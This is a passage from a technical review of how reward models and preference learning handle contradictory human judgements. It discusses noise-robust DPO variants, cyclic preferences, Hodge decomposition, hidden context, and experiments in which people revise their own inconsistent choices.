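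Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting raters by their self-consistency. A developer would multiply each rater's loss by a score for how well that rater's answers to repeated, reordered and reworded questions match. The score could be the average of the different checks or the lowest of them, in which case failing one check would disqualify the rater. A careful rater with unusual values would keep full weight, but so would a rater who always picks the longer reply. A careful rater who happened to get many close pairs would lose weight unless the score allowed for the difficulty of the questions.

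### Why a split does not reveal its error rate

We can't estimate a separate error rate for each pair from its answers alone, although separate rates would make sense because some pairs are much harder to judge than others. A 70–30 split, for example, fits any error rate from zero, with a utility gap of 0.85, to 30%, with an infinite gap. Asking more people gives a more precise estimate of the split, which a single judgement can't provide, but it doesn't narrow down the gap.

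If the error rate is the same for every pair, linked options can help reveal errors because the gaps between them have to add up. Suppose A is one point better than B, B is one point better than C, and 10% of the answers are wrong. Raters will then prefer A to B 68.5% of the time, B to C 68.5% of the time, and A to C 80.5% of the time. Someone who assumed no errors would infer a gap of 0.78 from each of the first two percentages, and would expect raters to prefer A to C 82.5% of the time, two percentage points more than they do.

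Detecting such a small shortfall reliably would take well over a thousand judgements of A and C. The calculation also depends on the logistic curve being exactly right, since error-free raters whose choices follow a slightly different curve could produce the same three percentages. If the pair A and C can have its own error rate, that rate alone can explain the shortfall, so the shortfall is no longer evidence about the other pairs. Any method that estimates a rate for each pair therefore needs further assumptions or data.

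### A rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues assume that certain features of the replies predict errors. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, uses the formula that allows for random answers, but replaces the fixed 5% error rate with a separate rate e for each pair. A small second model estimates e from the length of the replies, how predictable their text is to the language model, and the gap between their current scores. Each label's effect on training shrinks as e rises, reaches zero at 50% and reverses above that, so the same formula can keep, weaken, delete or flip a label.

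The small model's features do not depend on which reply the rater chose, so it can learn that raters make more mistakes when two replies differ greatly in length, but not that they favour the longer one. A bias towards length would cause errors only when the shorter reply is better, and the model can't express this because it gives each pair a single error rate. An older crowdsourcing model, FactorBT, can represent such a bias because it assumes that raters sometimes choose by irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen.

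In their main test, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-1B, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated ratings. They flipped up to 40% of the training labels, then measured how often the model preferred the right reply on clean test pairs.

| Training method | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Label smoothing | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
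| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

On a second dataset, HH Golden, flipping-aware DPO reached 98.8% with 40% of the labels flipped, and the best alternative reached 62.0%. On UltraFeedback, with the same share of labels flipped, it led the best alternative by 12 to 14 points with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

These results are almost too good, partly because of how the researchers chose which pairs to flip. They flipped pairs for which a formula, based on the same kinds of features as the method uses, gave a value above 0.8. Although the small model could use only the length features in these tests, its estimates closely matched the formula's values. The errors therefore followed a pattern that the method was well placed to find. They also violated the constant-rate assumption behind label smoothing and robust DPO, so the table shows what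 happens when that assumption fails and provides little evidence of how those methods handle random mistakes.

The "no flips" column is a better guide to ordinary data. There, flipping-aware DPO was about five points more accurate than ordinary DPO, but its replies were no better. An AI judge preferred them to the starting model's replies 66.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for ordinary DPO.

The order of training also mattered. With 20% of HH Golden's labels flipped, accuracy was 97% to 99% when the small error model started training before the preference model, and 77% to 85% when it did not. One would expect this if the data alone are not enough to tell whether a surprising label is an error or a preference. Xu and colleagues prove that the error model converges quickly to the right answer, but the proof assumes that the preference model is already correct.

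Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, assume instead that similar replies deserve similar ratings. Their method works on ratings of single replies, not on comparisons. It uses optimal transport, a way of matching two sets of items with the smallest total mismatch, to match people's ratings with the reward model's predictions. The mismatch is small if the two replies have similar texts and the rating is close to the prediction. The program leaves a fixed share of the ratings unmatched, mostly those with the largest mismatch, and trains only on the rest. It repeats the matching at every training step, so a rating left out early can return later, but each step still removes ratings.

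Pan and colleagues decide how much data to leave out using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a classifier rates as unlikely. It flagged 1% to 6% of the labels in the three datasets they tested on, 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, another human preference dataset. If 48% of SHP's labels were wrong, the labels would be almost useless, so the count probably includes many close calls and matters of taste. The researchers chose the three datasets because so few of their labels were flagged, which gave them a clean starting point, so they did not test the method on the kind of data where contradictions are most common.

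The assumption that similar replies should get similar ratings also fails in exactly the cases where a filter fails. If the text representation doesn't encode a user's nut allergy, the correct rating of a recipe with nuts will look like an outlier.

*CleanRM*, from October 2026, gets the missing information from a small set of trusted labels. It also works on single replies, and it estimates two error rates for each one: μ, the chance that a rater marks a good reply as bad, and ν, the chance that a rater marks a bad reply as good. The program first uses these rates to work backwards from each recorded label to an estimate of the true one:

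(recorded label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν), with 1 for good and 0 for bad

It then adjusts the rates until the corrected labels, taken together with the texts, resemble the trusted set as closely as possible. Optimal transport supplies the measure of resemblance. Finally, it trains the reward model with a corrected loss, which for a reply marked as good is

[(1 − ν) × loss for "good" − μ × loss for "bad"] / (1 − μ − ν)

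The formula for a reply marked as bad swaps the two rates and the two losses. If both rates equal e, this becomes the corrected loss of robust DPO. The method keeps every label in the dataset. Like robust DPO, it is unbiased if the rates are right, but it allows them to differ from one reply to the next.

*CleanRM* and the study by Pan and colleagues used the same three datasets and the same measure, R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Both studies deliberately added errors to the training data. Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, while in *CleanRM* the chance of a flip depended on a reward model's prediction for the reply, so their results are not directly comparable.

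| Dataset | Ordinary training, 20% flipped | Pan and colleagues | Ordinary training, flips vary by reply | *CleanRM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.09 | 0.31 | −0.19 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The improvements over ordinary training are large, but those over the best competing methods are only 0.01 to 0.03 for Pan and colleagues and 0.01 to 0.05 for *CleanRM*. Much of *CleanRM*'s gain comes from using a separate error rate for each reply. With one rate for the whole dataset, its R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.34 to 0.10, partly because the test's artificial errors were designed to vary from reply to reply.

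The trusted set was 5% of the training data, and on UltraFeedback about three fifths of that set was enough for most of the benefit. Checking a set this small takes much less work than checking every label. Language models trained with the resulting reward models also gave safer replies. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, Qwen3-8B scored 0.79 for safety, compared with 0.67 after ordinary reward training.

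In these experiments, the trusted labels were correct by definition, because they were the original labels before any flipping. With real raters, someone has to decide whose labels to trust. *CleanRM* illustrates varying error rates with two replies to a person who needs support, one offering practical help and the other empathy. It acknowledges that neither quality always matters more, but takes the practical reply as the true preference and counts choosing the empathetic one as noise. If the trusted labels came from people who value empathy more, the same method would correct the data in favour of the empathetic reply instead.

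## The case that a single utility scale is the wrong model

Keeping, removing and reweighting comparisons all rest on the assumption that each option has a true score and that contradictions are errors in measuring it. But if someone really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or if the members of a group want different things, the conflicting judgements can all be correct. A model fitted to all of them may give the options equal scores, which wrongly implies indifference, and a model fitted after a deletion imposes an order that the person or group does not have. More careful raters would not help, because no single set of scores describes these preferences.

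### Do individuals have cyclic preferences?

For more than half a century, psychologists have argued about whether a single utility scale can describe a person's preferences. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, offered students pairs drawn from five gambles. In 2007 prices, these ran from a 7-in-24 chance of $28.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $22.40, with each step adding 1 in 24 to the chance and taking $1.40 off the prize. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will choose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles. Between the first and last gambles, the same person may notice the difference in probability and choose the likelier prize, so their choices form a cycle.

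Eighteen students took a pretest, and the eight whose choices showed this pattern then judged all ten pairs 20 times each. Tversky expected that someone with consistent preferences who usually picks A over B and B over C would also usually pick A over C. By Tversky's test, five of the eight broke this rule to a statistically significant degree.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that people can break the rule without ever having a cyclic preference. They describe an adviser who meets a student on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, always at whichever of two proposed places is closer to that day's classroom. From closest to farthest, the places rank A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Over a term, the adviser picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time, although the preferences on any one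 day are consistent.

Consistent preferences that vary still have to obey a limit, called the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Suppose someone's choices come from a mixture of consistent orders, and they pick A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Both preferences must hold together at least 80% of the time, so that person must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. An adviser who picked A over C only 70% of the time would look more orderly than the adviser with three classrooms, but no mixture of consistent orders could produce those choices.

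When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this limit to Tversky's data, six of the eight students exceeded it, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students, without a pretest and with two more sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, two significantly exceeded the limit, both from the same student. The number of cycles, which many earlier studies had counted, was a poor guide to whether choices exceeded the limit. One student's choices stayed entirely within it but included 49 cycles among 200 triples of gambles, about as many as random choice would produce.

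That last result also shows how easy the test is to pass. Someone with a fixed cyclic preference who gives the wrong answer a third of the time would, on average, make exactly the same choices as the adviser with three classrooms. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of cyclic preferences might fit their data as well.

*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) therefore fitted models that allow cycles. In one of them, a person weighs the difference in probability between two gambles against the difference in prize. Among the 116 participants in Tversky's study and four repetitions of it, the choices of 35% gave strong statistical support to a model that breaks the majority rule, and the choices of 23% gave strong support to one that breaks the triangle inequality. These shares are hard to generalise because two of the studies had selected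 people who seemed prone to cycles and never tested the other 26. In the three studies that tested everyone, the choices of 1 of 18, 8 of 29 and 11 of 30 participants supported a model that breaks the triangle inequality.

The cycles were fairly predictable, however. Ranyard and colleagues used separate choices by the same people to predict who would break the majority rule. The later data supported a rule-breaking model for 20 of the 29 people predicted to break the rule, but for only 5 of the 31 others. Random errors would not recur like this, but someone who switches between consistent sets of preferences, like the adviser, might produce this pattern.

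Response times can help tell errors from preferences. People choose more slowly and make more mistakes when they like the options about equally, so a cycle caused by a mistake should usually include a slow choice. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) found that, in two earlier experiments with gambles, 54% of the cycles in one and 90% in the other consisted entirely of fast choices. Under their stricter formal test, someone counts as preferring A to B only if, for every possible time limit, the answers given within that limit favour A at least as often as B. Some cycles passed this test at every step, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that consistent preferences plus noise cannot explain those cycles, provided that people always answer faster when their preference is stronger.

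In the most frequent cycles, participants repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much bigger prize, which returned them to the option they had started with.

It is less clear that such cycles should be kept. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments that also found violations of transitivity using the method Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. But people were much more consistent when the display made it easier to weigh each option as a whole. If a different layout removes a cycle, the cycle looks more like a systematic error caused by the presentation than a lasting preference. Raters who compare two long replies feature by feature could make the same error.

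Some people probably have cyclic preferences between gambles, although researchers designed many of these gambles to elicit cycles. Cycles are likely to be rarer in preferences between ordinary chatbot replies, at least within one person.

### How consistent people form a cyclic majority

A group's preferences can form a cycle even if no member's preferences do. Suppose one rater ranks three replies A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. The arithmetic is the same as in the adviser example, with three people in place of three days.

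If each rater judges all three pairs, the dataset contains nine labels. A utility model fitted to all nine gives the replies equal scores, although no rater is indifferent. Deleting the minority label on each pair leaves a perfect cycle with no recorded disagreement on any pair. Deleting all the judgements of A against C produces the ranking A, B, C, which is the first rater's order. Deleting a different pair instead would produce the order of one of the other two raters, so in this example the choice of which pair to remove determines whose preferences the model follows.

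### Separating the scores from the cycle

Hodge decomposition avoids this decision by splitting the comparisons into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic remainder. Here it works on the log-odds of each pair, the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds estimate the gap between the two items' scores.

In the three-option example from the case for keeping every comparison, raters preferred A to B by 8 to 2, B to C by 8 to 2, and C to A by 6 to 4. If a single set of scores fully explained these preferences, the gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A would add up to zero, but they add up to 3.18. The decomposition assigns a third of this excess, 1.06, to each comparison as the cyclic remainder, and the rest of each gap is consistent with such scores.

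| Comparison | Log-odds | Explained by scores | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.39 | 0.33 | 1.06 |
| B over C | 1.39 | 0.33 | 1.06 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.65 | 1.06 |

The scores are 0.33 for A, 0 for B and −0.33 for C. The gaps are slightly wider than the 0.27 in the Bradley–Terry fit because the decomposition minimises squared errors in the log-odds instead of cross-entropy loss. The cyclic part accounts for 84% of the sum of squared log-odds in these judgements, and an ordinary utility model represents only the other 16%.

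For larger sets of options, the remainder is a combination of flows around many loops. This split is unique, and a computer can find it by solving linear equations. When raters have compared every pair, each option's score is its average log-odds against all the options, counting zero against itself. A unanimous pair has infinite log-odds, so the developer must first adjust its counts, for example by adding half a judgement to each side.

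A remainder can also arise by chance. With ten judgements per pair, the standard error of the 1.06 is about 0.43, so the remainder is about 2.5 standard errors from zero. That is fairly good evidence against a Bradley–Terry scale, but much weaker evidence that any rater has a cyclic preference. In the triangle inequality, the three percentages give 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1 by less than one standard error, so consistent raters who disagree with one another could easily have produced these counts.

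Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, with one judgement per pair. Hodge decomposition and the Bradley–Terry fit both give the three options equal scores, and Hodge decomposition puts the judgements entirely into the remainder, the part that scores can't explain. Equal scores erase preferences that the person may hold strongly. A ranking that reverses the fewest judgements preserves two of the three, but the choice of which one to reverse is arbitrary.

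Hodge decomposition and the fewest-reversals method can disagree even when there is no cycle. In an example from Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 10 to 1. The order A, B, C contradicts five judgements, and any order that starts with B contradicts at least six. Hodge decomposition still puts B first, with a score of 0.63 against 0.27 for A and −0.90 for C, because it takes account of how heavily B beat C. It is also much easier to compute than the fewest reversals.

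### Models that look at both options

Once a developer has separated out the cyclic remainder, it seems wasteful not to use it for prediction. The Bradley–Terry model predicts each choice from s(A) − s(B). A more general model replaces this difference with a function of both options:

P(A over B) = σ(g(A, B)), where g(B, A) = −g(A, B)

The condition on g only ensures that the order in which the options appear doesn't matter. An ordinary utility model is the special case where g is the difference between two scores.

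To see how such a function can hold a cycle, give each option two numbers, x and y, and let

g(A, B) = x(A) y(B) − y(A) x(B)

If A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle with a radius of about 0.9, the model predicts that two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. General preference models for language extend this idea by using a network to turn each reply into a longer list of numbers. The formula for comparing two lists changes sign when the replies swap places.

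*Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic, 2022) learns the two-option function with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar inputs have similar outputs and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) explains that the crucial choice is the kernel, a formula for how much a judgement of one pair should influence predictions about another. One kernel assumes that every preference comes from a utility function, while the intransitive kernel assumes only that swapping the options reverses the preference. Chau and colleagues can also use the learned function to find clusters of options that are comparable with one another.

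### What one scale does with people who differ

A function whose only inputs are the two options can record that 57% of raters prefer A to B, but not which raters do or why they differ. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions they were following or a passing mood.

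Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose that including information about the grants lowers utility by one point for 80% of users and raises it by ten points for the other 20%. Average utility then rises by 1.2 points. But the reply without the information wins four out of five comparisons, so the utility model scores it 1.39 higher. Every rater has answered correctly, and the comparisons contain no cycle that would alert the developer.

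Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when developers ask about every pair equally often and have enough data, the fitted scores rank the options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count, named after a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot, is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. In the three-option example, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, B 50% and C 40%, and the fitted scores put them in the same order.

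A Borda count counts how often people prefer an option and ignores how strongly they prefer it. In effect, it replaces each person's utility for an option with that option's rank, then averages the ranks. This works against the students who need grants, but it also stops a few people with extreme preferences from deciding the outcome.

The result creates a problem for data collection because voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under a Borda count. A rater who wants A to win and sees B as its main rival can help A by choosing C over B, even if B is better. An algorithm that filters out suspicious labels might then delete the honest answers of people who disagree.

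When hidden context affects every option in the same random way, as in Thurstone's simplest model, the fitted order matches the order of average utilities. Keeping every comparison works well in this case. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, however many there are. Replacing the utility model with a two-option function therefore does not solve the Pell Grant problem, because the comparisons contain no information about how much the grants mattered.

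Their own method, distributional preference learning, tries to detect such cases. It gives each option a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. In the simpler version, each option has a mean μ and a spread τ, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(τ(A)² + τ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is Thurstone's law with a different spread for each option. The option with the higher mean always has more than a 50% chance of winning, so this version still cannot represent a cyclic majority.

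Another version can represent cyclic preferences, because it learns a separate probability for each of several utility levels. For example, suppose A is equally likely to be worth 2, 4 or 9, B to be worth 1, 6 or 8, and C to be worth 3, 5 or 7. If the model draws each value independently, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each five times in nine.

The researchers tried both versions on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. Raters had chosen the more helpful reply in half of these and the less harmful reply in the other half, but the models were trained without information about which criterion each rater had used. In the version with a mean and a spread, the text explained 89% of the variation in utility when the model was trained on the helpfulness labels alone, 77% with the harmlessness labels alone, and only 53% with both. The method therefore detected a conflict that was not marked in the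 training data.

Another test measured how often the models preferred a harmful reply to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots. An ordinary utility model trained on all the labels preferred the harmful reply on 25.1% of the prompts. The version with several utility levels did worse, at 32.1%, when it ranked replies by their average utility, but improved to 13.4% when it ranked each reply by a value near the bottom of its range. The improvement came from avoiding replies on which the labels conflicted, which is useful when one of the objectives is safety. On the Pell Grant question, ranking replies this way might penalise information that some students badly need.

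### Declining to rank disputed options

Some decisions do not require a complete ranking. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, Mc Tavish and Ustun, 2025) sorts options into tiers and makes no comparison between options in the same tier. The developer sets the largest share of people that any comparison may overrule, which must be less than half.

The method draws an arrow from A to B whenever ranking B above A would overrule more than this share. Options on a loop of arrows go into the same tier, and the remaining arrows order the tiers. In one example, five people judge four options, and all five prefer both A and B to both C and D. If nobody can be overruled, A and B go in the top tier and C and D in the bottom one. Overruling one person is enough to find a single winner, and a complete ranking requires overruling two.

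If the same ten people had made all thirty judgements in the 8–2, 8–2 and 6–4 example, the method would put A, B and C in one tier at every permitted setting. This describes the group more accurately than scores of 0.33, 0 and −0.33. The tiers are also more stable than fitted scores. Kadekodi and colleagues prove that adding another option can merge tiers but never reverse the order of two existing options.

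The drawback is that most people have to judge most pairs. To be safe, the method treats a missing judgement as a tie, so it can rank A above B only if more than half of all the people have said they prefer A. That may be practical for a committee with twenty grant proposals, but a language-model dataset with many raters and one label per pair would end up as a single tier. If a developer did find several tiers and then trained an ordinary reward model only on comparisons between them, that would be another way of removing the disputed pairs.

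### A policy still has to choose

A chatbot has to choose a reply even when people's preferences among A, B and C form a cycle. Whichever it chooses, most people would have preferred one of the others. A function that compares two options at a time describes this correctly but gives the training algorithm no single score to increase. A tier that contains all three has the same problem, and Kadekodi and colleagues suggest treating such a tier as a sign that the group needs to deliberate further.

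One answer is to choose at random. In the three-option example, if a policy writes A 43% of the time, B 14% and C 43%, raters comparing its replies with any one of the options would split evenly on average, so no fixed choice can beat it. The standard formula, applied to the Bradley–Terry scores with a starting model that is equally likely to write each reply and a penalty strength of 1, gives A 43%, B 33% and C 25%. The form of the model therefore changes what users see. It is doubtful that the first policy would leave them better off, since it writes C three times as often as B, although raters preferred B to C by 8 to 2.

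If the cycle comes from three people with different tastes, it is better to find out who is asking and give each person the reply they want. This requires the developer to know something about the user, and a separate utility scale for each person would then be enough. Random choice suits only cycles within one person's judgements, which are probably rarer.

The extra freedom of two-option functions also makes it easier to fit noise. A scale for 100 options has 99 gaps to learn, while an unrestricted two-option function has 4,950 separate values, one for each pair. On a scale, judgements of A over B and B over C are evidence that A is better than C, so they can correct a mistaken judgement of that pair. An unrestricted function learns nothing about A and C from the other two pairs, and if each pair has only one label, it can reproduce every mistake in the data. Real models reduce this problem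 by sharing information between similar pairs, but they do not remove it. Benavoli notes that models of this kind need substantial data to learn properties such as transitivity, which a utility model has from the start.

### Do the richer models predict better?

If single scales misdescribe people, models without that restriction should better predict judgements outside their training data. Chau and colleagues conclude that preferences no utility function can rank are ubiquitous in real datasets. But they report only that their method was competitive with the best alternatives on real and simulated data, which is a modest result for a model that can represent everything a utility model can and more.

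Kadekodi and colleagues report a more practical benefit in a case study on detecting toxic comments, a task on which people often disagree. Their selective rankings improved the trained model's performance and brought its predictions closer to the views of a plurality of users. This supports accounting for disagreement when preparing labels, but the study did not test whether the preferences were cyclic.

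For some data, replacing a single utility scale would gain very little. The AI judges in *Taming the Judge*, for example, produced cycles on only 4.9% of questions with four answers each. Reversing one of a question's six comparisons is always enough to remove the cycles. The best ranking for each question would therefore match about 99.2% of the judges' labels, and even a perfect two-option function could add only 0.8 percentage points. Human raters may be less consistent than these judges, but the Skywork team also accepts a transitive model as an approximation.

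Hidden context seems to matter more than the form of the scale. On new helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF, an ordinary utility model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels was right 68.2% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues' version with a mean and a spread reached 68.4%, and their version with several utility levels reached 66.2%. But an ordinary utility model trained on the helpfulness labels alone reached 72.6%, with about half the data. This model no longer had to give one score to replies that raters had judged by two different standards, though it kept the single scale and nobody had removed errors from its labels.

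## The case for letting people settle their own contradictions

Filters, weights and richer models are all ways to infer from other labels what someone meant when their answers conflict. Asking the person may be simpler. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, argue that a choice people make after seeing their own inconsistency is closer to what they would choose with full deliberation and no errors of reasoning. If so, the settled answer is better evidence of their preferences than either original answer.

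Sometimes people revise their answers without being asked, for example by re-ordering a list. The developer still has to decide what to do with the old order.

### What a re-ordering does to a log

Suppose a user ranks ten films, which implies 45 comparisons, and later drags the eighth film up to third place. This reverses its comparisons with the five films it passes and leaves the other 40 unchanged.

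The developer could keep only the later list. Keeping both turns the five reversed pairs into ties and counts the other forty twice. A compromise is to keep both but give the older list less weight the further apart they are in time, for example by halving its weight for every 30 days between them.

| Rule | Five reversed pairs | Other forty pairs | Fitted place of the moved film |
|---|---|---|---|
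| Latest only | New order | Count once | Third |
| Older list at half weight | 2 to 1 for the new order | Count 1.5 times | Level with the film that was fourth |
| Keep both | 1 to 1 | Count twice | Level with the film that was fifth |

The last column follows from the Bradley–Terry model, which orders the films by their weighted wins when every pair has the same total weight. Keeping both lists therefore puts the moved film in a position the user never gave it. The fitted model also doesn't treat all five reversed pairs as ties. It gives the film that was originally third an 89% chance of beating the moved film, although their two recorded comparisons split evenly.

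The moved film reaches third place only if the old list has less than a fifth of the new list's weight. With a 30-day half-life, the two lists must be at least about 70 days apart.

Keeping both lists also makes some preferences look better supported than they are. Thirty-six of the 45 pairs do not involve the moved film, so they are counted twice even though the user may not have thought about them again.

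The ranking program in *Resorting Media Ratings* keeps all the comparisons it derived from the user's old ratings, adds each new answer to them, and has no command for withdrawing any of them. If an old rating put one film above its neighbour, a single opposite answer only produces a tie, and the user has to give a second one to outweigh the rating.

### Corrections, changes of taste and wavering

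The best rule depends on why the user moved the film. If the earlier list contained a slip, or the user's taste has changed suddenly, the developer should use the latest list. When tastes drift gradually, older answers may still be informative, so it makes sense to weight answers by age. Koren and Bell found that modelling such drift improved predictions of ratings. If the user is wavering between films they like about equally, the developer should keep both lists.

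Weighting by age works badly for corrections. Someone who fixes a slip within a minute has given unusually clear evidence that the first answer was wrong, but the two lists get almost equal weight because they are almost the same age. The moved film ends up near fifth place, although the user has just said it belongs in third.

The log does not record the reason, so the developer may need to ask for it. Benjamin and colleagues asked people why they had revised their inconsistent choices. In 45.7% of cases, people said they had made a mistake the first time; in 38.4%, that answering the questions had changed what they wanted; and in 9.4%, that some of the options were equally good. Those revisions all came within a single session, so slow changes of taste are probably more common in a film list that someone edits over several years.

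### What has to give way

A new judgement can conflict with several old ones that were consistent with each other. Haret and Wallner study which of the old ones to give up, using a branch of logic called belief revision. *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* gives the example of a streaming service whose data indicate that a user prefers an arthouse film to a biopic and the biopic to a comedy. The user then says the comedy is better than the arthouse film. Accepting this creates a cycle, so the service has to drop at least one of the two earlier comparisons.

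One approach is to choose the new order that reverses the fewest pairs. "Comedy, arthouse, biopic" and "biopic, comedy, arthouse" each reverse two pairs, while "comedy, biopic, arthouse" reverses all three. The rule excludes the last order but leaves the other two tied.

Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, rank the old comparisons by importance to decide which to keep when a new judgement contradicts them. Their procedure accepts the new judgement and keeps every old comparison that is not part of a cycle with it. It then adds back the remaining direct comparisons, starting with the most important, and skips any that would create a new conflict. If two equally important comparisons cannot both be added back, it leaves out both.

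Suppose the old order is A, B, C, D and the user now prefers C to A. D stays last because the change does not affect it. If "A over B" matters more than "B over C", the new order is C, A, B, D. If "B over C" matters more, it is B, C, A, D.

The theory leaves open where the ranking of importance should come from. If raters mark some preferences as "much better" and others as "slightly better", those labels provide a natural ranking. Otherwise, the service could ask them where the biopic belongs.

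Dragging a film avoids much of this ambiguity because the user chooses one specific list. If the user of the ten-film list had said only that the eighth film was better than the third, five lists would fit that statement with just five reversals each. The eighth film moves up to third place in one list, the third film drops to eighth in another, and both films move part of the way in the other three.

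Haret and Wallner assume that the new judgement comes from an authoritative source and must be accepted. This assumption suits a correction or a firm change of mind, but if someone is wavering, their new judgement should not override the old ones.

### Showing people their inconsistent choices

Benjamin and colleagues tested the idea on 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices between retirement investments. Many of the choices appeared again in a different format. For example, one version showed a gamble in two stages and another showed only the final chance of each outcome. If a student chose differently in the two versions, the program displayed both choices and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. The student could change either choice, both or neither.

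The program also looked for cycles and asked students to rank the options involved, though they could tick a box to decline. Of the 596 students, 237 returned two to four weeks later and repeated the exercise. Across both sessions, this group revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs to make them consistent, and agreed to rank the options in 72.9% of the cycles. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3% of those possible, and other inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4%.

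When students refused to rank a cycle, they most often said they did not know what they preferred (45.6% of refusals). Only 15.0% of refusals were because the options seemed equally good. Recording a tie would therefore misdescribe many of these cases, and it might be useful to let raters answer "I don't know".

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was transitivity, under which someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it determine a choice or to choose for themselves, knowing that the result could affect their pay. They then chose between lotteries that had led people to break these rules in earlier studies.

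Most participants (83%) selected transitivity, but 43% of them then broke it at least once. The researchers showed participants each conflict between a rule they had selected and their own choices. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave both unchanged. The experiment also included the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C, to test whether people would follow any rule they were shown.

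| Rule the participant had selected and broken | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Same choice when a pair is repeated | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six sensible rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Opposite of transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% |
| All six opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

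In the remaining cases, participants made some other change. The results for transitivity and repeated pairs are the most relevant because those rules forbid cycles and reversals. Participants usually treated both as mistakes, although the numbers are small.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data one rule at a time. People revised their choices to fit the sensible rule significantly more often than its opposite for only two of the six rules. These were transitivity and the rule that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when C is not available. For the rule about repeated pairs, the difference was not significant, but there were only seven violations of the opposite rule, so the test could easily have missed a difference. Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people, which tested only the rule about removing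 an option and confirmed the original pattern with smaller effects.

How people are asked may matter too. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach, which first introduces the rules in the abstract, with work by Humphrey and Kruse that confronts people directly. According to Bayle and colleagues, Humphrey and Kruse found that people kept breaking a more complicated rule, independence, even after reading arguments for it. Under independence, mixing the same third lottery into two others should not change which one a person prefers.

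### Pressure to be consistent

People might revise their answers because they think a sensible person would be consistent, or because they think the researcher wants them to. To check for this, Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that already agreed. Students changed only 1.9% of these, so being asked to reconsider was not enough to make them revise. But students were not told on those screens that their choices conflicted, so this check could not measure the pressure of being told.

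Better evidence comes from one kind of inconsistency that did not decline. Some students chose differently depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment. The rate of this inconsistency was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end, even though the program pointed it out in the same way as the others. If students had simply wanted to look consistent, this rate should have fallen too.

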